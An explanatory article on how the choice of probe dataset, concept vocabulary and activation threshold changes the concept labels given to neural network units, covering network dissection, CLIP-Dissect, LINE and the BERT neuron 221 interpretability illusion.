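# How the choice of probe dataset and activation threshold changes the concept label of a neural network unit

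## How a network unit gets a concept label

A unit label is a word or short phrase, such as "bus" or "song titles", that researchers give to one small part of a neural network to describe the inputs it responds to most strongly. Labelling units is part of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. To get a label, researchers run a collection of images or text (the probe dataset) through a trained network, pick out the inputs that produce the strongest responses in the unit, and look for what those inputs have in common. The label depends on the probe dataset and on the activation threshold, the level above which researchers count a response as strong.

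### Units and activations

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer, using weights set during training, and outputs a single number, called its activation for that input. Early work on labelling units in image networks mostly used convolutional networks, which group their neurons into channels. A channel applies the same weights at every position of the image, so it produces a grid of activations called an activation map. In AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that many of these studies used, the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) has 256 channels, each producing a 13-by-13 activation map.

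*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything that turns the network's input into a single number. This includes neurons, channels, directions (weighted sums of several neurons) and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. The labelling procedures need only the activations, so the same procedures work for different kinds of unit.

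A trained network comes with no description of what its units do. Labels would let a person follow the intermediate steps of a decision, and researchers hope this will help them make networks safer and more reliable. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) compares labeling units to earlier neuroscience experiments, in which researchers recorded from one brain cell while showing various images and found that the cell responded to edges at a particular angle.

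### Reading the top-activating examples

The simplest way to label a unit is to rank the inputs in a probe dataset by the unit's activation and look at the top of the list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the procedure down as a search for the image x′ with the highest activation a(x) in a set I of images that the network had not seen in training:

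x′ = argmax a(x), over all x in I

In practice, people look at the few images that activate a unit most strongly. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) computed a unit's activation on about 10 million image regions, sorted the regions by activation, removed near-duplicates and displayed the 16 strongest. Some of the units they showed had an obvious theme, such as people or text, but one responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They displayed separate regions instead of an average image because an average would have hidden such mixtures.

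Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, paid workers to label units. They studied two networks with the same architecture, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, reduced to the region responsible for the activation. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues planted three images that did not belong to detect careless workers. A unit's score was the share of images that fitted its theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Many of the themes in the later layers of the scene network were objects, although it was trained without object labels.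 Based on the workers' answers, 15 units in its last convolutional stage responded to buildings and six to lamps.

This was hard to do routinely because human reading is slow and newer networks had far more units. Szegedy and colleagues had also raised a more fundamental difficulty. They repeated their search with random directions in place of single units, on a network for handwritten digits and on AlexNet, and found that the top images for a random direction shared a theme about as convincingly as the top images for a unit. If that holds in general, a recognisable theme is poor evidence that the unit is special.

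### Network dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a set of images with concepts already marked, instead of a human reader. They treated each unit as if it were outlining a concept in the images, and measured how well its outlines matched the marked ones for each concept.

The images come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset that the group built for this purpose by merging five existing datasets. ADE covers scenes, objects and their parts. Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part add more objects and parts, OpenSurfaces adds materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset adds textures. An automatic procedure also assigned one of eleven colour names to each pixel. The merged set contains 63,305 images, according to course slides from the University of Cambridge.

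| Category | Average images per concept | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 491 | 584 |
| Scene | 38 | 468 |
| Part | 854 | 234 |
| Texture | 140 | 47 |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 |
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 |

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give the total as 1,197 concepts in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version of the work, although the rows of the table add up to 1,376. When merging the datasets, the group combined synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labelled "cat", "leg" and a colour such as "black" in Broden. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, while the others follow the outlines of things.

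The procedure first runs every Broden image x through the network, without further training, and stores each unit's activation map A(x).

Next comes the activation threshold T, the value above which a unit counts as active. Bau and colleagues set it separately for each unit, so that

P(a > T) = 0.005

where a is the unit's activation at a position drawn from all positions of all its maps. T is therefore a quantile threshold: whatever the scale of a unit's activations, the top 0.5% of them lie above it. For a unit in AlexNet's conv5, 63,305 images with 169 positions each give about 10.7 million activations, of which some 53,500 count as strong.

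The activation maps are much coarser than the annotations, so the next step enlarges A(x) to the resolution of the annotated image. Bilinear interpolation fills in the values between the original grid points. Calling the enlarged map S(x), the activation mask M(x) is the set of image positions p where it reaches the threshold:

M(x) = { p : S(x, p) ≥ T }

The quantile is computed from the small maps, but the threshold is applied to the enlarged ones, so the masks may not cover exactly 0.5% of the pixels. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a simplified release of the code, enlarges the maps with a faster function, so its results differ slightly from those of the original, according to its documentation.

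The mask then meets the annotations. Let L(x) be the set of positions in image x that carry a given concept. The score of the unit for that concept is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The bars stand for the number of pixels in a region. Both sums run over images before the division, so the result is a single score for the whole dataset, not an average of per-image scores. It is 0 if the regions never overlap and 1 if they always match exactly.

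Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the measure with six pictures instead of pixels: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit is active only on the dogs and the cat. The concept "dog" shares two pictures with the unit, and together they cover three, so the IoU is 0.67. "Animal" shares three pictures with the unit, and together they cover all six, so its IoU is 0.5. "Pet" covers exactly the same pictures as the unit, so its IoU is 1.

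Bau and colleagues compute the sums only over images that have at least one labelled concept from the same category as the concept being scored. They do this because Broden merges datasets that label different categories. A street photograph with no texture labels may still contain a chequered surface, and including it would penalise a unit for responding there. The sums for "chequered" therefore include only images with a texture label, while the sums for a colour include every image, since all have colour labels. The threshold T is computed from the whole dataset, regardless of the concept.

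After scoring a unit against the full list of concepts, the researcher keeps the one with the highest IoU. If that IoU exceeds the acceptance cut-off of 0.04, the concept becomes the unit's label and the unit counts as a "detector" for it. Otherwise, the unit gets no label. Several concepts may exceed the cut-off for the same unit, but it still gets only one label.

An MIT results page reports that 99 of the 256 units in a conv5 layer matched a total of 61 concepts. One unit was labeled "car" with an IoU of 0.19 and another with 0.05, while six units were labeled "tree" with scores between 0.04 and 0.06. Higher scores occur in larger networks, such as the 0.293 that the group's project page for *Network Dissection* lists for a "train" unit in ResNet-152, a much deeper classifier.

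Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement. Using AlexNet units for which people had already agreed on a description, they showed raters 15 images with the regions of strongest activation highlighted and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In conv5, the raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attributed to a lack of suitable low-level concepts in Broden. The two procedures sometimes gave quite different labels for the same unit, such as "windows" from people and "chequered" from network dissection.

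### From counting detectors to naming units

In the 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how interpretable a whole layer is, rather than to label particular units. They counted the different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer, and called this count the number of unique detectors. They used it to rank architectures (ResNet was highest, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet) and to compare training tasks. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects.

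*Network Dissection* (Bau and colleagues, 2017) also tested whether units are more interpretable than random directions. It rotated the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes, mixing them into 256 new directions. This loses no information, since a later layer can undo the rotation exactly. The rotated version had 80% fewer unique detectors, which is good evidence that units are more interpretable than arbitrary directions, at least for this network and this measure. Such a comparison can be valid even if a fair number of labels are wrong, provided that wrong labels are about as common before and after rotation. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, made the same comparison on a ResNet-50 from which they had removed a step that sets negative activations to zero. They found that rotation no longer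 reduced the number of interpretable units.

From the start, a concept label could also be read as a description of what a single unit does, because the word "detector" already describes a unit that way. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues present network dissection as a way of "providing meaningful labels" to individual units, and they use those labels to explain single decisions. When a classifier assigned one photograph to "gardening", the units that contributed most were labeled person, arm, plate and potted plant. Press coverage quoted on the project page went further and described tracking an AI's decisions back to single neurons.

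In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues set out to "identify the semantics of individual hidden units". For example, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on scenes got the label "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. They then tested the unit as an airplane classifier on ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs. A simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They also switched off the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, which had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. This cut the network's accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Tests like these support a claim about a particular unit much better than the best match on a list of concepts alone, but the labelling procedure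 does not include them.

### The choices a user makes

Anyone who labels a unit has to settle five things:

- the probe dataset, meaning the images or text to run through the network
- the concept vocabulary, the list of concepts from which the label can come
- the activation threshold, or for someone reading top-activating examples, how many of them to read
- the score that measures how well a concept matches the unit
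- the acceptance cut-off, the lowest score at which a match becomes a label.

Choosing Broden as the dataset also sets the concept vocabulary, because the annotations belong to its images. In 2020 Bau and colleagues separated the two choices by replacing human annotations with a segmentation model, a network that outlines concepts in any image. A script in their later code, *dissect_all.sh*, has settings for the dataset, the segmentation model, the quantile and the minimum IoU at the top of the file. The score is as open a choice as these settings, and Oikarinen and colleagues compare 18 scores. The studies described above made the following choices.

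| Choice | Zhou and colleagues, 2014 | Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Bau and colleagues, 2020 (scene classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe dataset | about 200,000 images of scenes and objects | Broden | held-out images from Places365, a scene dataset |
| Concept vocabulary | open: workers used their own words | 1,197 annotated concepts | 1,825 concepts from a segmentation model |
| Activation threshold | the 60 strongest images | top 0.5% of activations | top 1% of activations |
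| Score | share of images that fit the theme | IoU | IoU |
| Acceptance cut-off | 75% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

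## Choosing the annotated images

Network dissection can name the concept a unit responds to only if the probe dataset contains images of that concept and an annotator has marked it in them. Most users take both the images and the annotations from one ready-made dataset, so their choice of dataset also determines the available concept names, the detail of the annotations and the frequency of each concept. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, states that the diversity of the examples and the quality of the labels limit every method that uses a dataset to characterise units.

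### What comes with a dataset

Researchers see a unit's activations only on the images they run through the network, and two datasets can show the same kind of place differently. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues compared ADE20k and Pascal, two of the datasets that Broden merges, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room around it, whereas those in ADE20k show the whole room. A unit that responds to sleeping dogs might activate strongly on Pascal's bedrooms and hardly at all on ADE20k's. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) found that even small changes to the same images can change a unit's label.

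A unit's label can only be one of the concepts annotated in the dataset, and the annotations determine how specific it can be. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the same units with ADE20k and Pascal, three units got "sea" from ADE20k and "water" from Pascal, and another got "crosswalk" from ADE20k and "road" from Pascal. Two units labelled "person" with ADE20k were labelled "hair" and "head" with Pascal. Such differences are mostly harmless because a reader can see that the labels are related.

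Base rates are harder to notice. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. This matters because the quantile threshold, which the researcher recomputes on each dataset, keeps the activation mask at about 0.5% of the pixels whatever the images contain. Write m for the share of pixels in the mask and c for the share that carries a concept. The two regions cannot share more than the smaller of these, and together they cover at least the larger, so

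IoU ≤ min(m, c) / max(m, c)

With m at 0.005, a concept must cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels to reach the acceptance cut-off of 0.04. No unit can be labelled with a concept outside that range, however well it detects the concept.

If a concept is rare in the dataset, the unit's label can also change to a different concept. Suppose an imaginary unit responds most strongly to dogs, its mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, and a dog fills a tenth of any image it appears in. Dogs then cover 1.2% of Pascal's pixels. The whole mask can lie on dogs, which gives "dog" an IoU of 0.5/1.2, or 0.42. On ADE20k, dogs cover only 0.05% of the pixels, so even a mask that includes every dog has nine-tenths of its area elsewhere, and "dog" cannot score above 0.10. If the rest of the mask falls on carpets, and carpets cover 1% of the pixels, "carpet" scores about 0.43 and becomes the label, even though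 the unit still responds most strongly to dogs.

### One network, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They took a ResNet18 trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and ran network dissection on the layer before its output, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). They kept the 123 units that passed the 0.04 cut-off on both datasets.

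The main text of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper reports that 60 of the 123 units (49%) got very different labels, but the appendix, which lists every unit, gives 69 (56%). The examples below include their judgement of each pair of labels.

| Unit | Label on ADE20k | IoU | Label on Pascal | IoU | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 | similar |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 | similar |
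| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 | similar |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 | very different |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 | very different |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 | very different |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | tv | 0.086 | very different |

Ramaswamy and colleagues give no rule for what counts as "very different", and some of their decisions are debatable. They class "runway" and "airplane" as similar, but in the appendix they class "car" and "bus" as radically different. A stricter or looser reader would get a different total, although "pool table" and "horse" are very different by any reasonable standard.

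The comparison also leaves out 389 of the layer's 512 units, which did not pass on both datasets. The figure of 49% or 56% therefore describes only the units that looked interpretable on both. Some of the excluded units may have passed on one dataset and failed on the other, and for someone labelling units, going from a label to no label is also a change. Ramaswamy and colleagues also did not compare two random samples of one dataset, which would have shown how many labels change through sampling alone.

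They found similar disagreement when they explained the network's outputs instead of its inner units, using a simple model that predicts each scene class from the annotated concepts in an image. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

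### Missing names and rare objects

The disagreement would be less worrying if both labels were correct but incomplete. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as buses and tents, and each dataset may reveal a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by scoring each of the 69 units for both of its labels on both datasets. Only 7 units passed 0.04 for both concepts on the same dataset, so the researchers concluded that the disagreement was not due to units responding to several concepts.

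That conclusion holds only if the two datasets use the same names, and often they do not. Of the 69 units, 27 have the Pascal label "bus", "airplane", "train", "tvmonitor" or "pottedplant", and all 27 score exactly 0.0 for that name on ADE20k. Among the units whose labels agree, the ADE20k versions of these names are "autobus", "plane", "railroad train" and "plant", so ADE20k contains such objects under other names. If no pixel is labeled "bus", every unit's IoU for "bus" is zero. The zeros therefore probably come from the wording of the concept list, and for these 27 units both concepts could have passed only on the Pascal images.

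Network dissection keeps the concept with the highest IoU, so the winning score is an upper limit on what a unit would have scored under ADE20k's own names. Unit 257 was labeled "tent" with an IoU of 0.042, so "autobus" cannot have scored higher than that. The unit probably responds weakly to the buses in ADE20k or detects too few of them. Unit 446 was labeled "pool table" with an IoU of 0.193, so televisions could have scored 0.15 on the same images without changing the label.

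Rare objects cause a similar problem even when the concept names match. Unit 239 scores 0.171 for "horse" on Pascal and 0.011 on ADE20k. If ADE20k has few horses, a good horse detector would get a low score there, for the reason given above. A low score on a dataset with few examples of a concept is weak evidence that the unit does not detect it.

Some of the failures support Ramaswamy and colleagues. Units 172 and 173 were labeled "car" on ADE20k and "bus" on Pascal, where "car" scored only 0.015 and 0.013 for them. Other units scored 0.093 and 0.156 for "car" on the same images, so Pascal had the "car" label and enough cars to match. Units 172 and 173 therefore do not seem to detect both cars and buses. The 7 units that passed on both concepts are not clear cases of several meanings either. Their pairs include water and boat, table and wine glass, and bed and curtain, which often appear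 next to each other in a picture, where a coarse activation mask can cover parts of both.

Switching from ADE20k to Pascal thus changes both the vocabulary and the image content. This comparison shows that a label may not carry over to another dataset, but it cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

Another experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the images. It uses TCAV, a method for finding the direction in a layer that matches a given concept. The user trains a linear classifier on the layer's activations to separate images with the concept from images without it, and the classifier's weights give the direction. The researchers did this separately on ADE20k and Pascal for 32 concepts that both datasets annotate under the same name. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular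 ones, averaged below 0.1 and was highest for "ceiling", at 0.267. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 92.0 on ADE20k and 88.1 on Pascal, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Missing names cannot explain this result. The fitting may explain part of it, because a layer has many correlated units, and two classifiers can weight them very differently while sorting the images equally well. Still, anyone who treats such a direction as the only one for a concept should expect other images to give a different one.

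### Matching the training images

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset whose distribution is similar to that of the training data. To check the fit, they reset the network's final layer and retrain it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions, keeping the earlier layers fixed. If the probe images cover what the network learned to distinguish, the new layer should recover most of the predictions. It recovered 63.7% on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. The same check on a bird classifier, using test images from its own dataset, CUB, recovered 89.3%.

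The check needs no annotations, so a user can run it on any set of images before labelling any units. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret the percentages as upper limits on how much of the network an explanation from that dataset can capture. The percentages probably reflect dataset size as well as fit, since ADE20k has almost twice as many images as Pascal and more images make the retraining easier.

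A bad mismatch between the probe dataset and the network's training data can produce labels that score highly but make little sense. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, labelled 2,048 units of a ResNet50 that identifies bird species. They used a variant of network dissection that labels several ranges of a unit's activations separately and can combine up to three concepts in a label with "and", "or" and "and not". With ADE20k as the probe dataset, the best matches in the highest range included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Neither concept appears in the bird dataset, yet the IoU for "pool table" is eight times the usual cut-off, so a reader could not tell from the score that the label is a poor fit for this network.

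"Pool table" also recurs in the results for the scene classifier. Seven of its units have that label on ADE20k but seven different labels on Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and tv. Neither group of researchers explains the pattern. Perhaps units respond to a large, flat patch of one strong colour when the dataset contains nothing closer to their usual input. When one label keeps appearing on unrelated units, a user should suspect the dataset before concluding that the network has many detectors for that concept.

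La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. For the bird classifier, explanations based on ADE20k scored 1.51 for relevance to the task, compared with 4.30 for explanations based on bird images and a list of bird concepts. The ADE20k explanations scored only slightly lower for alignment with the highlighted regions (3.17 against 3.32), so checking the pictures alone would not have revealed their low relevance.

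The advice to match the training data is sound but often hard to follow. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that few datasets have detailed annotations, which is why so many studies use Broden. Sometimes the training data is also unavailable. DINOv3, one of the image networks whose units Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) labelled in *LINE*, was trained on LVD-1689M, which is not public, so users can only guess which images would be similar.

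A probe dataset that matches the training data also shows only what the unit responds to on familiar images. Someone who wants to know how the unit behaves on hospital scans or night-time photographs needs a probe dataset of those images. Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that an explanation applies only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. They tested network dissection on a single scene classifier, so the size of the probe dataset's effect in other networks is uncertain, but their reasoning does not depend on the exact size.

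### Labels from an open vocabulary

Some newer methods have an open vocabulary, so they can label a unit with words that don't appear in the probe images' annotations. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from methods that choose from fixed labels, as network dissection does, and methods that combine such labels with logical operators.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, built such a method on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to judge how well a text fits a picture. The user supplies any set of images and, separately, any list of words. CLIP scores every image against every word, and the network under study supplies the unit's average activation on every image. The method then looks for the word whose scores best fit the unit's strongest images. Oikarinen and Weng's basic formula for a word t and the set B of images that activate the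 unit most is

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

The first term is high if CLIP rates t as a good description of all the images in B. The second term lowers the score of words that would also suit the top images of most other units in the layer, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the version they prefer, the top 100 images belong to B to different degrees, with slightly less weight for each step down the ranking.

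The CLIP-Dissect paper tested its method on the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit stands for one class and so has a known correct label. The probe images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures with no dogs or birds. The method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. For instance, it correctly labelled two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network dissection could not have done this, since a concept that is absent from the images always has an IoU of zero. CLIP-Dissect can succeed because a heron unit responds more to some of these pictures than to others, and CLIP's scores for "heron" rank them in a similar order.

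More than half of the dog and bird units got the wrong name, though, so the images still matter. CLIP-Dissect separates the images from the words, so Oikarinen and Weng could vary one while holding the other fixed. The comparison of ADE20k and Pascal did not allow this. They used a language model to score how similar each label was to the true class name, where 1 means the same.

| Probe images | Concept vocabulary | Similarity to the true name |
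|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | Broden concepts | 0.42 |
| ImageNet validation images | 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet validation images | 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet validation images | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet validation images | ImageNet class names | 0.97 |
| Broden images | 20,000 common words | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 20,000 common words | 0.37 |

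Replacing Broden's concepts with 20,000 words raised the similarity from 0.42 to 0.53 when the images came from ImageNet. Replacing Broden's images with ImageNet's raised it from 0.39 to 0.53 when the concepts were the 20,000 words. The concepts and the images therefore each matter, by roughly similar amounts. The value of 0.97 is a special case because the concept list included the exact answers. Even then, the choice of images made a large difference. The method picked the correct class name for 95.0% of the units with ImageNet images, 70.5% with Broden and 46.2% with CIFAR-100. This supports the advice to choose images that match the training data, at least for output units. Units inside the network have no official names to compare with, so the same test cannot be run on them.

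The number of images also affects the label. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that CLIP-Dissect gave the same unit different labels for larger and smaller samples. CLIP-Dissect also inherits CLIP's limits, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images. They judged its descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

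La Rosa and Gilpin kept the IoU score but replaced the human annotators with a segmentation model that can outline any concept the user lists, in any set of images. This let them label the bird classifier on bird photographs, for which no suitable outlines existed. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 could outline only the concepts it had learned in training.

They also compared labels based on human outlines with labels based on the model's outlines, using the scene classifier's units, the ADE20k images and ADE20k's own list of concepts both times. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges. From lowest to highest, the two versions shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts. Agreement was worst for the strongest activations, which most labelling methods rely on.

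Many of these disagreements are mild. One unit got "CD player" from the human outlines and "video player" from the model's, probably for the same kind of object. La Rosa and Gilpin found that 12% of all concepts changed because the two sources divide things up more or less finely. For another 17%, the old and new concepts appear together in more than half of the relevant images. For the remaining 19%, the two concepts rarely or never appear together and are not obviously related, even though the pictures and the list of concepts stayed the same.

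Even with an open vocabulary, the concept list must include the right word. One unit of the scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows, but ADE20k's list has no such concept, and both versions labeled the unit "trade name". After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and ran the segmentation again, these appeared in the label and the IoU rose. However, adding a word can also change the outlines of unrelated concepts, because the segmentation model must assign every pixel to something on the list. If the right word is missing, it assigns a wrong one, and if the list contains both "animal" and "cat", it can assign only one of them even though both are correct. La Rosa and Gilpin saw no large changes in their labels but advise users to watch for them.

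Zaigrajew and colleagues let a language model extend the list. Their method, LINE, starts with ten of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, five whose photographs strongly activate the unit and five chosen at random. The language model is given the scores so far and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on these becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general description, the concept with the highest score becomes the label. On average, 25% of the units ended up with a label that was not on the starting list, and one unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

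This removes the need for annotated images but adds a dependence on the generator and on the starting list. LINE cannot test a concept that the generator fails to draw, so it is poorly suited to medical or satellite images. It also missed a feature related to graduation clothes because none of the ImageNet names it started from led it to that concept. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched to another image generator, the labels scored lower on a benchmark that uses pictures from the original generator, but about the same on a test with real images. Label quality thus seems to depend little on which of these two generators a user picks, although individual units' labels may have changed even if the average quality did not.

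Most open-vocabulary methods still require users to choose images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which labels units using models that process both images and text, uses ImageNet and COCO for everyday photographs and ISIC 2019 for skin lesions. For the skin images, it also replaces the general CLIP model with one made for dermatology. Because open-vocabulary methods don't need annotated images, users can choose images that suit the network, whereas network dissection often forces them to choose between suitable images and annotated ones.

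## Choosing the text corpus: the BERT neuron that seemed to mean three things

Text rarely comes with concepts labeled, so researchers who label the units of a language model usually read each unit's top-activating examples and describe the common theme in their own words. This doesn't require a concept vocabulary, but they still have to choose a corpus, and a unit's top examples can share a clear theme in one corpus and an unrelated theme in another. The best-known example is a neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

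### Neuron 221

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers and recalculates these vectors in each of its 12 layers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each of the 768 numbers in the last layer as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values.

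Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same network on three text corpora, and neuron 221 seemed to respond to a different concept in each. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. Someone who read only this corpus would probably label the neuron "song titles". In passages from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium in 2006 or a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a sample from online novels, the top sentences described people handling objects, such as a character pulling a document from a briefcase or taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat.

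Each list on its own would justify a label, and someone who saw only one list would have no reason to expect the other two. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion".

### How often the theme changes

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, they collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora.

| Corpus | Sentences | Some themes that readers saw in it |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | programming, relationship advice, school exams |
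| Wikipedia question-answering passages | 58,645 | military conflict, population statistics, etymology |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | Olympic facts, school districts, television shows |
| Online novels | 198,085 | quoted speech, flirtation, medieval Europe |

They used BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, without fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task). BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and researchers often use the marker's vector in the last layer as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues did the same. If x is this vector, the activation of neuron d is the number in position d:

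a(x) = x_d

The researchers picked neurons at random and listed the ten sentences in a corpus that activated each neuron most, which amounts to a threshold by rank. Two annotators looked at each set and decided whether several of its sentences shared a pattern in topic, wording or form, such as length. Some sets contained random sentences from the corpus instead. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were random.

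| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns in the top sets were also stronger, covering 6.8 of the ten sentences on average compared with 5.1 in random sets, so the themes are not just imagined. But they often depend on the corpus. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Random directions showed patterns as often as single neurons did.

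That average is weakly supported. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they annotated 25 neurons, but their results cover only 25 sets of sentences, between five and eight per corpus. Annotating 25 neurons in all four corpora would give 100 sets, so the average may come from only a few neurons. Disagreement between annotators can also raise the average, because two people may describe the same ten sentences differently. The study also lacks a baseline from two random samples of one corpus, as does the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal.

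### Why one neuron shows unrelated themes

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora, each of which covers a narrow range of English. They trained a linear classifier to predict each sentence's corpus from its vector, and it easily separated most of the corpora. A two-dimensional map of the vectors also showed a distinct cluster for each corpus.

Ranking sentences by one neuron uses only one of the 768 numbers. The top Quora questions and the top sentences from novels can therefore have similar activations on that neuron but differ in almost everything else.

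Merging the corpora might not reveal the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activation ranges of each corpus's top ten sentences, for every neuron and every pair of corpora. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. A reader who merged two such corpora would see only one of them in the top ten and might conclude that the label holds for both. Keeping a separate list for each corpus is safer.

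The separation of the corpora explains why the themes differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the sentences within a list share a theme because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction are then likely to include close neighbours, which tend to share a topic or form even if the direction itself has no meaning.

They tested this with a locality score. For each top sentence, they measured its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus, using all 768 numbers. They also measured how similar the top sentences were to each other. This gives two histograms of similarities, h₁ and h₂, and the score is their intersection over union:

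L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

Here i indexes the histogram bars. A score of 1 means the top sentences are as similar to each other as they are to their nearest neighbours, which suggests they all come from one neighbourhood.

Directions in which annotators saw a pattern had an average score of 0.026, compared with 0.010 for those without one. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0004). Directions with a pattern scored higher in all four corpora, although the difference could be due to chance in each of the two Wikipedia corpora (p = 0.09 and 0.06). This supports the idea that patterns come from neighbourhoods. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that neighbourhoods are the main source of patterns, which is harder to accept when the scores are so close to zero. The scores may be low partly because of how finely the histograms divide the similarities, but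 they don't show that neighbourhoods account for most of the patterns.

Some sentences also appear in the top-ten lists of many neurons. On the Quora corpus, the lists for all 768 neurons have 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different sentences fill them. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appears in 56 lists, one about songs similar to a Noel Gallagher track in 40, and one about a television show in 32. These are also the questions least similar to the rest of the corpus. The most unusual 1% of questions take up 48% of the places.

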